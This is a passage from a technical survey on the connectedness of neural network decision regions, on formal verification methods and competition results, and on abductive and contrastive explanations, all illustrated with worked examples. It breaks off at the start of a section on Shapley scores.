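The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 5) are both in class 1. Any path between them crosses the strip where x₂ is between 1 and 4, which contains no class 1 inputs. The class 1 region therefore has two separate parts, although the network meets the conditions on width and rank.

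The theorem can also fail for leaky ReLU without the width condition. In one example, the layers narrow to a single neuron and widen again, and class 1 consists of two separate regions, where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4. In an experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained leaky-ReLU networks with one hidden layer on two features. Networks with two hidden neurons had connected regions, as the theorem requires, but three neurons were enough to produce disconnected ones. The rank condition is less restrictive in practice because training almost never produces a weight matrix that lacks full rank.

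The theorem assumes unbounded features, which also matters for formal explanations. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) show in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that, even with leaky ReLU, a class region can be connected in the whole space but split into separate parts inside a bounded box. The path that joins the parts runs outside the box, through inputs that are not in the feature space. They also prove a weaker result that covers ReLU: if no hidden layer has more neurons than there are features, every connected part of a class region extends to infinity, so the network cannot enclose one class completely inside another.

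Beise and colleagues tested this by training ReLU networks to separate an inner sphere from an outer one. Networks with only as many neurons per layer as input features never reached perfect accuracy, but some with one more neuron per layer did. On MNIST, networks with layers much narrower than the 784 input pixels still classified every training image correctly, so the limit on shape evidently did not stop them from fitting real data.

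### Paths and surfaces inside the regions of image classifiers

For large image classifiers, the evidence about connectedness comes from experiments. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between inputs of the same predicted class in CaffeNet, an early classifier of photographs. Their algorithm starts with the straight segment between two inputs. If the segment leaves the class, the algorithm takes the midpoint, changes it slightly if necessary to bring it into the class, and repeats this on the two halves.

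The experiment used 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings. In the first, both inputs were ordinary photographs. In the second, one was a photograph from another class, and in the third, one was an image of random noise. These images were altered slightly so that the network gave them the required class. The algorithm found a path between the inputs every time. This is evidence that the regions are connected, but the algorithm checked the class only at sampled points along each path, and testing 1,000 pairs cannot rule out a small separate part of a region elsewhere.

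A connected region can still have holes. It is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point within the ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether class regions are simply connected by trying to fill loops with surfaces. They took four images with the same predicted class, joined them into a loop with Fawzi and colleagues' method, and stretched a mesh of four-cornered patches across it. Their program accepts a patch if all the points in a grid sampled on it have the right class, or if its four corners have the right class and are within half a grey level per pixel of each other on average. It divides any other patch into four, up to 14 levels deep, and moves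 new corners into the class where necessary.

The program filled all 6,000 loops tested on six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some surfaces were much harder to construct than others. The average number of patches ranged from about 4,500 for one classifier to about 24,000 for another.

Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The other 643 loops may surround holes, or may only need a finer mesh. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same class, so they first subtracted each class's average score to get enough variety to test. Because of this adjustment, the two groups differ in more than training.

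In a control experiment on an artificial region with a known hole, the program could not fill a loop around the hole, and so detected it, when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level. It missed the hole when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. An accepted surface can also leave the class between the sampled points. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two surfaces more densely, six of 8,450 points had the wrong class, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small. The method also allows pixel values outside the valid range, so a surface may pass through points outside the feature space. The results support simple connectedness at the tested resolution, but they do not prove it for any of these classifiers.

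### Counting class changes along a line

A straight line can leave a connected region and enter it again. In Nguyen and colleagues' ReLU example, the inputs (1.5, −1) and (−1, 1.5) are both in class 2, but their midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), is in class 1. A path through (1.5, 1.5) joins the two inputs without leaving class 2. Experiments that find many class changes along straight lines therefore do not contradict those that find connected regions.

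Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, counted these pieces on segments between random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images. They trained three types of network with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They compared the average count with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on its training images and its error on new ones. Networks with fewer pieces had smaller gaps, with a correlation of 0.98 within each type of network and 0.93 across all three.

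One of the types, ResNet18, averaged about 3.3 pieces per segment at the end of training. Two random CIFAR-10 images have different classes 90% of the time, so a network that classifies both correctly must average at least 1.9 pieces. ResNet18 thus averaged only about 1.4 more than this minimum. The correlation was weaker in some other settings, falling to 0.78 for one network on ImageNet. For ResNet18, it was −0.53 early in training and reached 0.98 only by the hundredth pass through the data. The count seems to be a useful summary of a trained network, but the correlation does not show that fewer pieces cause better generalization.

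Li and colleagues use linear regions to limit how many constant-class pieces a segment between two inputs can have. Their limit applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and a single output that determines the class. Along the segment, each neuron can switch at most once, and only if it is active at one end. If A neurons are active at one end and B at the other, the segment passes through at most A + B + 1 linear regions. The output can cross the threshold at most once in each region, so the segment has at most A + B + 2 constant-class pieces.

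### Connected regions that are not convex

Many explanations in later sections cover convex sets. These include explanations that fix some features and let the others vary over intervals, and explanations that join several linear inequalities with "and". How much of a class region such an explanation can cover depends on how close the region is to being convex.

The image experiments suggest that real class regions are connected but not convex. Fawzi and colleagues mixed images of the same predicted class in random proportions. Mixtures of two images stayed in the class about 80 percent of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually left it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) studied a network that distinguishes ships from planes, with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. They found that 89 percent of the straight segments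 between correctly classified ships stayed in the ship region, and that paths of several segments joined all the ships. They conclude that the region is star-shaped, meaning that straight segments from one central point reach every other point without leaving the region. Their evidence does not establish this, because such paths can exist even if the region has no central point.

Even a star-shaped region may be a poor fit for a convex explanation. Consider a ReLU network with ten features between 0 and 1 that predicts class 2 when

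ReLU(x₁ − 0.9) + … + ReLU(x₁₀ − 0.9) > 0,

which means that at least one feature is above 0.9. The class 2 region fills 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of the feature space, or about 65 percent. It is star-shaped, because moving from any of its points straight towards (1, …, 1) never lowers a feature.

The class 1 region is a cube, so some hyperplane separates it from any convex set inside class 2. The largest convex set inside class 2 is a slab where one particular feature is above 0.9. This slab fills 10 percent of the feature space, so one convex explanation can cover at most about 15 percent of the class 2 region. With 100 features and a threshold of 0.99, the limit drops to about 1.6 percent.

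In the worked example, both class regions are convex, and a single linear inequality covers each one completely. In the ten-feature network, by contrast, covering class 2 takes ten slabs, one for each feature, joined by "or".

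## How can a computer prove that a set of inputs lies in one class region?

A formula φ over the features, such as x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, describes a set of inputs. The methods in later sections all depend on checking whether every input that satisfies φ receives class c. A verifier does this by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies φ but receives another class.

### The search as a formula

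Kolárik and colleagues write the search as a formula ψ with three parts, all of which must hold. For the worked example and class 1, they are:

- the network: z₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ and z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃; h₁ equals z₁ if z₁ > 0 and otherwise 0, and h₂ depends on z₂ in the same way; s₁ = h₁ − 4h₂ and s₂ = −h₁ + 4h₂
- the domains: x₁, x₂ and x₃ are between 0 and 4
- "the class is not 1": s₂ > s₁

ψ alone has a solution for every input in class 2, such as (1, 4, 1). Adding φ leaves only the class 2 inputs that satisfy φ. If φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") has no solution, no class 2 input satisfies φ, which proves the claim. Any solution gives the feature values of a counterexample.

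There is no solution when x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. Since x₂ is at most 4, z₂ is at most 0, so h₂ = 0. The score of class 1 is then 2x₁ + x₃, which is at least 4, and the score of class 2 is at most −4. The weaker condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 3 does not guarantee class 1. The input (0, 4, 3) satisfies it and gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so the score is −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2.

### Solvers that split into cases

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a formula that combines logic and arithmetic has a solution. The ReLUs are the only non-linear part of ψ. Once the solver assumes a state for each ReLU, only linear inequalities remain, and standard methods can quickly tell whether these have a solution. With φ: x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, every case ends in a contradiction:

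| Case | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| h₂ active | z₂ > 0 requires x₂ > x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, but x₂ ≤ 4 |
| h₂ inactive, h₁ active | s₂ > s₁ becomes −z₁ > z₁, but z₁ > 0 |
| both inactive | s₂ > s₁ becomes 0 > 0 |

Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but three checks are enough here because the first contradiction does not involve h₁. Many solvers use this idea systematically by recording which assumptions led to a contradiction and skipping all other combinations that contain them. Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, also splits on the states of ReLUs. It runs only on ordinary processors, which *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes as a serious limit for large networks.

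Mixed-integer programming replaces the two cases of a ReLU with a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. In the cube, z₂ is between −8 and 4, so four inequalities describe h₂:

h₂ ≥ 0,  h₂ ≥ z₂,  h₂ ≤ 4a,  h₂ ≤ z₂ + 8(1 − a)

If a = 1, the constraints force h₂ = z₂, and if a = 0, they force h₂ = 0. The solver then minimizes s₁ over the inputs that satisfy φ. In this network s₂ = −s₁, so an input is in class 1 exactly when s₁ ≥ 0. The minimum is 4, which proves that every input satisfying φ is in class 1, with s₁ at least 4 above the threshold.

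### Bounds on the scores

Finding the exact minimum can take a very long time in a large network, but a proof needs only a lower bound, a number that is certainly no higher than the minimum. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) describe the usual test in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The verifier computes a lower bound on the lead of class c over every other class, and if this bound is positive, all inputs in the set are in class c.

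Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get a bound. In the cube, h₁ is between 0 and 12 and h₂ is between 0 and 4, so s₁ is at least 0 − 4 × 4 = −16. The condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 does not improve this bound, because x₁ and x₃ can each still take any value from 0 to 4.

The CROWN family of methods keeps track of linear expressions in the features instead of single numbers. If a ReLU could be either active or inactive, these methods enclose its bent graph between two straight lines. For z₂ between −8 and 4, the graph lies on or below the line from (−8, 0) to (4, 4), so h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 8)/3. Substituting this into s₁ = h₁ − 4h₂ gives

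s₁ ≥ 2x₁ + x₃ − (4/3)(x₂ − x₁ − x₃ + 8) = (10x₁ − 4x₂ + 7x₃ − 32)/3.

Among inputs with x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, the right-hand side is smallest at (0, 4, 4), where it is −20/3, or about −6.7. This bound is better than −16 but does not prove the claim. The straight line allows h₂ to be 8/3 at that point, whereas in the network h₂ = 0 and s₁ = 4. Mixed-integer programming solvers usually begin by letting a be any number between 0 and 1, which gives the same bound of −20/3.

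In this small example, using φ to calculate the range of z₂ would have shown at once that h₂ is inactive. In larger networks, some ReLUs usually remain open however carefully one calculates their ranges, and the errors from the straight lines add up from layer to layer. But the method is fast because graphics processors can compute linear bounds for many sets of inputs in parallel.

### Branch and bound

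Branch and bound combines bounds that are quick to compute with case splits. As De Palma and colleagues describe it, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. For each one, it looks for a counterexample and then computes a bound. If the bound is not good enough, it splits the subproblem in two, usually by assuming that a ReLU is active in one half and inactive in the other. The claim is proved once the list is empty.

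In the worked example, the verifier completes the proof with one split. The first bound, −20/3, is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on whether h₂ is active. If h₂ is inactive, s₁ = 2x₁ + x₃, which is at least 4. If h₂ is active, no input satisfies φ.

A verifier can also split the range of a feature, but this may never finish. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example with features x and y between 0 and 1. The network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y, so the output is never above 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, and linear bounds give 1.5. Halving the range of x n times, always keeping the upper half, lowers the linear bound to 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is still about 1.001 after ten halvings. Halving the range of y as well does not help, because the box nearest (1, 1) always contains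 points on both sides of the line y = x.

Cutting along that line settles the question with two subproblems, because the output is y on one side and x on the other, and neither can be above 1. Hjort and Rezine built a verifier that makes such slanted cuts. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than a verifier that halves the range of one feature at a time.

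### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier either proves the claim, finds a counterexample, or leaves the claim undecided. It is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it proves every true claim (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). De Palma and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier never leaves a claim undecided, so it must also find a counterexample to every false claim.

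Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "undecided" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "proved" whenever it finds none is complete in the first sense, but unsound because it may miss one. Linear bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the bound of −20/3 illustrates. Branch and bound on ReLUs can be both sound and complete, since a network has finitely many combinations of ReLU states and a suitable method can solve each exactly. In practice, users set time limits, and a complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the claim undecided. This affects explanations, which may need hundreds of such results.

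### Hardness in theory and in competition

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Szász and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Given the state of every ReLU, a computer can check for a counterexample by solving linear inequalities, but n hidden neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations of states. The hardness proof translates logical formulas into networks, much like the proof about counting linear regions.

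The worst case does not determine how verifiers perform on typical networks. The best evidence on this comes from an annual competition, most recently described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools entered the main track, which had 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. These are some of its results:

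| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Translated logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network is more than a thousand times larger than the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Difficulty also depends on the set of inputs, and some of the VGG-16 instances vary only a single pixel. Transformers also contain non-linear operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. On the older ACAS Xu benchmark, instances originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances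 within a limit of about two minutes each.

The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The tools differ in hardware and in other ways, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. Still, most counterexamples in these benchmarks seem easy to find, while most of the proofs seem to need more sophisticated methods.

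These success rates do not carry over directly to other networks, because the organizers and participants chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, for example, they removed instances that a basic version of CROWN could prove. In a separate test on six image classifiers trained to make verification easier, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. It ran out of time on 5 percent of the claims overall and on 14 percent for one of the networks.

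The image benchmarks also mostly concern very small sets of inputs. In the vision transformer instances, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. By contrast, the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 covers half of the cube. Good results on small neighbourhoods are therefore weak evidence that a verifier can handle explanations that leave many features completely free.

### Rounding in the deployed network

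The formula ψ treats features, weights and scores as real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order of additions inside a network depends on the hardware and software, and can even vary between runs.

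Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the exact scores correctly and still fail to bound the scores that the deployed network computes. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the order can vary, the verifier has to account for the worst order, which they suspect is NP-hard to find.

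Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that certifies that every input within a distance ε of a given input has the same class. The program uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly one class's lead over another can change. Although the program has a formal proof of correctness and uses exact arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for each of three ordinary image classifiers, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among the certified test images found none at the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

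For ordinary networks, rounding seems to matter mainly for inputs extremely close to the boundary. Networks from untrusted sources are a greater concern. Murray showed that someone who controls the weights can greatly enlarge the rounding errors with almost no loss of accuracy. For one such network, 24 of the 9,549 certificates for test images were false at the normal distance.

Murray's solution is a new certifier that requires a larger lead. It calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the distance ε and adds this to the required lead. It takes milliseconds per input and rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted. The larger lead eliminates few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recover most of those lost. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the underlying theory, but the program that runs is a separate Python program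 without such a proof.

Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations, with general tools for checking software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers (354 to 375, depending on its settings) but also 25 to 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, in its basic setting, gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 tasks. General software tools evidently cannot yet replace specialized verifiers.

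Rounding also complicates checking the counterexamples that tools report in the competition. The organizers run each one through the network with a fixed version of the software. The input must satisfy the conditions exactly, but if the output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points. Such a counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

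### Trusting the encoding and the solver

Even in exact arithmetic, a proof applies only to the formula the verifier received, and a translation mistake can make that formula differ from the intended network or property. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old file format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs accepted slightly different files. The new format has a formal grammar and shared programs for reading it. One entrant, Agate, still could not process strict inequalities. As the tie rules showed, whether an inequality is strict can determine whether a claim is true.

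Solvers also contain bugs, and some use numerical shortcuts that can make them unsound. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition produced at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

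A count of known errors can miss false proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition accepts a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the winner, and the competition counted them all as correct. Yet ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision transformer benchmark is poor at exposing unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed the images for which a standard attack found counterexamples. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its score is not enough to establish that.

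A proof certificate would make such results checkable. In the worked example, the case where h₂ is active leads to three inequalities:

x₂ − x₁ − x₃ > 0,  x₁ + x₃ − 4 ≥ 0,  4 − x₂ ≥ 0

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 > 0, so no input can satisfy all three. A reader can check this sum without knowing how the solver found it. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has a certificate of this kind, though the solver may have to multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers before adding them. A certificate for the whole claim lists each case with its sum, and a small program checks that the sums are correct and that no case is missing.

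Certificates can be very large, since a proof with millions of cases needs millions of sums. Most experts also believe that some true claims have no short certificate in any format, because otherwise the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Research on generating certificates for neural networks dates to at least 2022, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Certificates would remove the need to trust the solver, but someone would still have to check that the formula describes the right network and the right property.

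## Which features are enough to settle a single decision?

A verifier can only prove something about a set of inputs, so explaining the decision on one input means choosing a set around that input. The simplest choice is to fix some of the input's features at their values and let the others take any value in their domains. If the classifier assigns the same class to every input in this set, the fixed features are enough to settle the decision.

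*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of a bank that accepts a loan application if the applicant is employed and is either male or a property owner. Alice is a woman with a job who rents a flat in the city centre, and the classifier rejects her. Her gender and her lack of property are enough to settle the decision, since she would be rejected with or without a job and wherever she lived.

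### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let v be the input and c its class. A set X of features is a weak abductive explanation if

for all x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

there is an x in the feature space such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Abductive and contrastive explanations are weak ones that have no proper subset with the same property. Alice's only abductive explanation is {gender, ownership}, and her contrastive explanations are {gender} and {ownership}. An abductive explanation answers "Why did the bank reject me?", and a contrastive one answers "Why did it not accept me?"

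An abductive explanation is a guarantee because its definition uses "for all". A contrastive explanation is much weaker because its definition uses only "there is". As Ignatiev and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, it enables a change of class but does not guarantee one. The difference has no effect in Alice's case, because a yes-or-no feature has only one other value, but it matters a great deal for features with many values.

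An explanation from which no feature can go is subset-minimal, but it need not be the smallest one available. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, studied a published decision tree that diagnoses a disease from nine features. One patient's diagnosis has four abductive explanations:

- petechiae (small spots under the skin)
- age and vomiting
- age and neck stiffness
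- age, place of residence, seizures and headache

The last explanation has four times as many features as the first, yet removing any one of its features breaks the guarantee. In this field, "minimal" usually means subset-minimal, while the smallest explanations are called "minimum" or "cardinally minimal".

### From prime implicants to abduction

The idea comes from the logic of yes-or-no functions. An implicant is a list of conditions that together guarantee a "yes", and it is prime if dropping any one condition removes the guarantee. In the dolphin classifier, "no gills and many teeth" is a prime implicant, because neither condition is enough alone.

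Huang and Marques-Silva trace formal explanations to a 2018 paper by Shih, Choi and Darwiche, which used prime implicants to explain the decisions of Boolean classifiers. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva restated the idea in terms of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. In the general form given by Kolárik and colleagues, abduction starts with a theory T and an observation O and looks for a formula that is consistent with T and, together with T, implies O. Here T describes the network and the domains, O is the statement that the class is c, and the formula lists the values of the fixed features.

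This change made it possible to explain many more kinds of classifiers, because finding prime implicants of a Boolean function requires Boolean features, whereas abduction only requires a solver that can check the implication. Many papers still use the older name "PI-explanation", or "sufficient reason", for the same thing.

### All explanations of the input (1, 1, 3)

In the worked example, an input is in class 1 exactly when 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ ≥ 0. To test whether a set of fixed features settles the decision at (1, 1, 3), we give the free features their worst values, which are 0 for x₁ and x₃ and 4 for x₂.

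| Fixed features | Lowest value of 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| none | −16 | (0, 4, 0) |
| x₁ | −10 | (1, 4, 0) |
| x₂ | −4 | (0, 1, 0) |
| x₃ | −1 | (0, 4, 3) |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | none |
| x₁ and x₃ | 5 | none |
| x₂ and x₃ | 11 | none |

No single feature is enough and every pair is, so the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

The same table gives the contrastive explanations. With only x₁ fixed, the counterexample (1, 4, 0) differs from (1, 1, 3) in x₂ and x₃, so {x₂, x₃} is a weak contrastive explanation. The rows that fix only x₂ and only x₃ give {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. The last three rows show that changing a single feature never changes the class, so all three pairs are minimal.

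These three contrastive explanations look alike, but they differ greatly in how easily changing their features changes the class. With x₁ = 1, about 15.6 percent of the possible combinations of x₂ and x₃ lead to class 2. With x₂ = 1, 1.7 percent of the combinations of x₁ and x₃ do. With x₃ = 3, only 0.13 percent of the combinations of x₁ and x₂ do, because x₂ must be above 3.75 and x₁ close to zero.

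The value x₃ = 3 therefore almost settles the decision alone, but the definition allows no exceptions. Bassan and colleagues report that critics often call the strict definitions rigid because a few remote counterexamples can force an explanation to include many more features. Some papers therefore accept a set of features if the class stays the same with a high enough probability.

### Why each kind determines the other

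A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one element of every set in the family. In the worked example, any two features hit all three pairs, but a single feature misses the pair of the other two. The minimal hitting sets are therefore the same three pairs.

This illustrates a theorem that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) for every input and every classifier they could express in logic. **The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.** Their proof uses Raymond Reiter's 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems. The statements x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 contradict the formula ψ, which describes inputs outside class 1. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of these statements that still contradicts ψ, and a contrastive explanation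 is a minimal set whose removal resolves the contradiction.

A direct proof takes only a few steps:

1. The two definitions negate each other. Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside Y are not a weak abductive explanation.
2. Fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check, so adding features to a weak abductive explanation gives another one. The features outside Y are therefore a weak abductive explanation exactly when they include a whole abductive explanation.
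3. It follows that Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when no abductive explanation lies entirely outside Y, which means that Y hits all of them. The minimal sets with this property are the contrastive explanations.
4. Adding features to a weak contrastive explanation also gives another one. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones.

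The theorem lets us work out the contrastive explanations from the abductive ones, or the reverse, without going back to the classifier. For the patient above, every contrastive explanation must include petechiae, because petechiae alone form an abductive explanation. Age appears in all three of the other abductive explanations, so petechiae and age together form a contrastive explanation. Without age, a contrastive explanation needs petechiae, vomiting, neck stiffness, and one of residence, seizures and headache. This gives four contrastive explanations, one with two features and three with four, so changing a single feature could not alter this diagnosis.

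Marques-Silva notes as a corollary that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. The theorem also helps find a smallest abductive explanation, since this is a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation (a smallest hitting set). According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), computing contrastive explanations and then a smallest hitting set is often quicker than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

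### Finding one explanation by deletion

The basic method for computing an abductive explanation starts with all features fixed and goes through them in some order. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the other features that are still fixed guarantee the class. If they do, the algorithm frees the feature for good. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed. Here are two runs on the worked example:

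| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | frees x₁ | keeps x₂, because of (0, 4, 3) | keeps x₃, because of (0, 1, 0) | {x₂, x₃} |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | frees x₂ | keeps x₁, because of (0, 4, 3) | keeps x₃, because of (1, 4, 0) | {x₁, x₃} |

Each feature needs to be tested only once, because if freeing it allows a counterexample, that counterexample remains possible when fewer of the other features are fixed. The number of checks therefore equals the number of features, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

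If one of these checks runs out of time, the algorithm can keep the feature fixed, as it would if it had found a counterexample. The result is still a weak abductive explanation, so its guarantee holds, but it may include unnecessary features.

Testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass would be quicker but unsound, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out. In the worked example, each of the three features passes when the other two are fixed, yet freeing any two of them allows a counterexample. They also describe a circular problem in choosing the testing order, since a good order tests unimportant features early, but the user hoped to learn from the tests which features are unimportant. Faster algorithms deal with both problems in various ways.

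### One decision, several correct explanations

The deletion algorithm can produce any abductive explanation if it tests the features outside that explanation first, so the order of testing determines which explanation the user sees. For the patient above, every order that tests age before petechiae gives petechiae alone as the explanation. Every order that starts with petechiae gives an explanation of two or four other features.

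All of these explanations are true, so none of them is *the* reason for the diagnosis. A feature that one explanation omits may still have influenced the diagnosis. For example, {x₂, x₃} omits x₁, but both of the other explanations contain it.

A single explanation can hide discrimination. Suppose Alice's bank accepts an application from a man who has a job and owns a house. One abductive explanation is {employment, ownership} and another is {employment, gender}. The bank could truthfully report the first without mentioning that gender plays a part in its decisions. Ruling out a role for gender requires checking whether it appears in *any* abductive explanation, which a single run of the deletion algorithm cannot do.

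Listing every explanation is only sometimes practical. For example, a classifier with 20 yes-or-no features might predict class 1 if at least ten of them are "yes". If all 20 are "yes", every set of ten features is an abductive explanation, and there are 184,756 such sets. That list would be useless to a reader, even though one sentence describes the classifier completely.

### Explanations within a limited distance

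The counterexample (0, 4, 3) moves x₂ from 1 to 4, across most of its domain, but a user may only care about smaller changes. A distance-restricted abductive explanation, as Kolárik and colleagues define it, guarantees the class only for inputs that agree with v on the fixed features and are within ε of v. The distance can be Euclidean or, more commonly for this purpose, the largest change in any single feature.

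Suppose each feature of (1, 1, 3) may change by at most 2. Then x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 3, and x₃ ranges from 1 to 4, the largest value in its domain.

- Fixing x₂ is enough, since 6x₁ + 5x₃ is at least 5 and 4x₂ is 4.
- Fixing x₃ is enough, since 6x₁ + 5x₃ is at least 15 and 4x₂ is at most 12.
- Fixing x₁ is not enough, since (1, 3, 1) gives 11 against 12 and is in class 2.

If each feature may change by at most 1, no feature need be fixed. In that case 6x₁ + 5x₃ is at least 10, and 4x₂ is at most 8. The only abductive explanation is the empty set, and there is no contrastive explanation at all. Working through all values of ε gives five different answers for the same decision:

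| Largest change allowed (ε) | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.22 | the empty set | none |
| 1.22 to 1.89 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |
| 1.89 to 2.2 | {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₂, x₃} |
| 2.2 to 2.75 | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |
| above 2.75 | the three pairs | the three pairs |

A set of features that is enough at one distance is also enough at every smaller distance, so explanations tend to get shorter as ε shrinks. They also guarantee less, because they only cover inputs within ε. For example, x₃ settles the decision for ε = 2 but not for the whole cube. The explanation at ε = 1 is empty because the decision is robust at that distance. Class 2 is more than one unit away, so no feature has to be fixed to rule it out.

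A feature can also drop out and return as ε grows. x₁ is part of an explanation at ε = 1.5, part of none at ε = 2, and part of one again at ε = 2.5. Whether a feature matters to a decision therefore depends partly on the distance, which the user chooses. Using a single ε for all features also assumes that their units are comparable. In a patient's record, a change of 2 could mean two years of age or two degrees of body temperature.

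Most work on large networks uses distance-restricted explanations, because verifiers work much better on small regions of the input space. For an image, such an explanation lists pixels that, if kept fixed, guarantee that slight changes to the other pixels won't change the predicted class. Larger changes to the other pixels might still change it.

### Do Shapley scores measure relevance?

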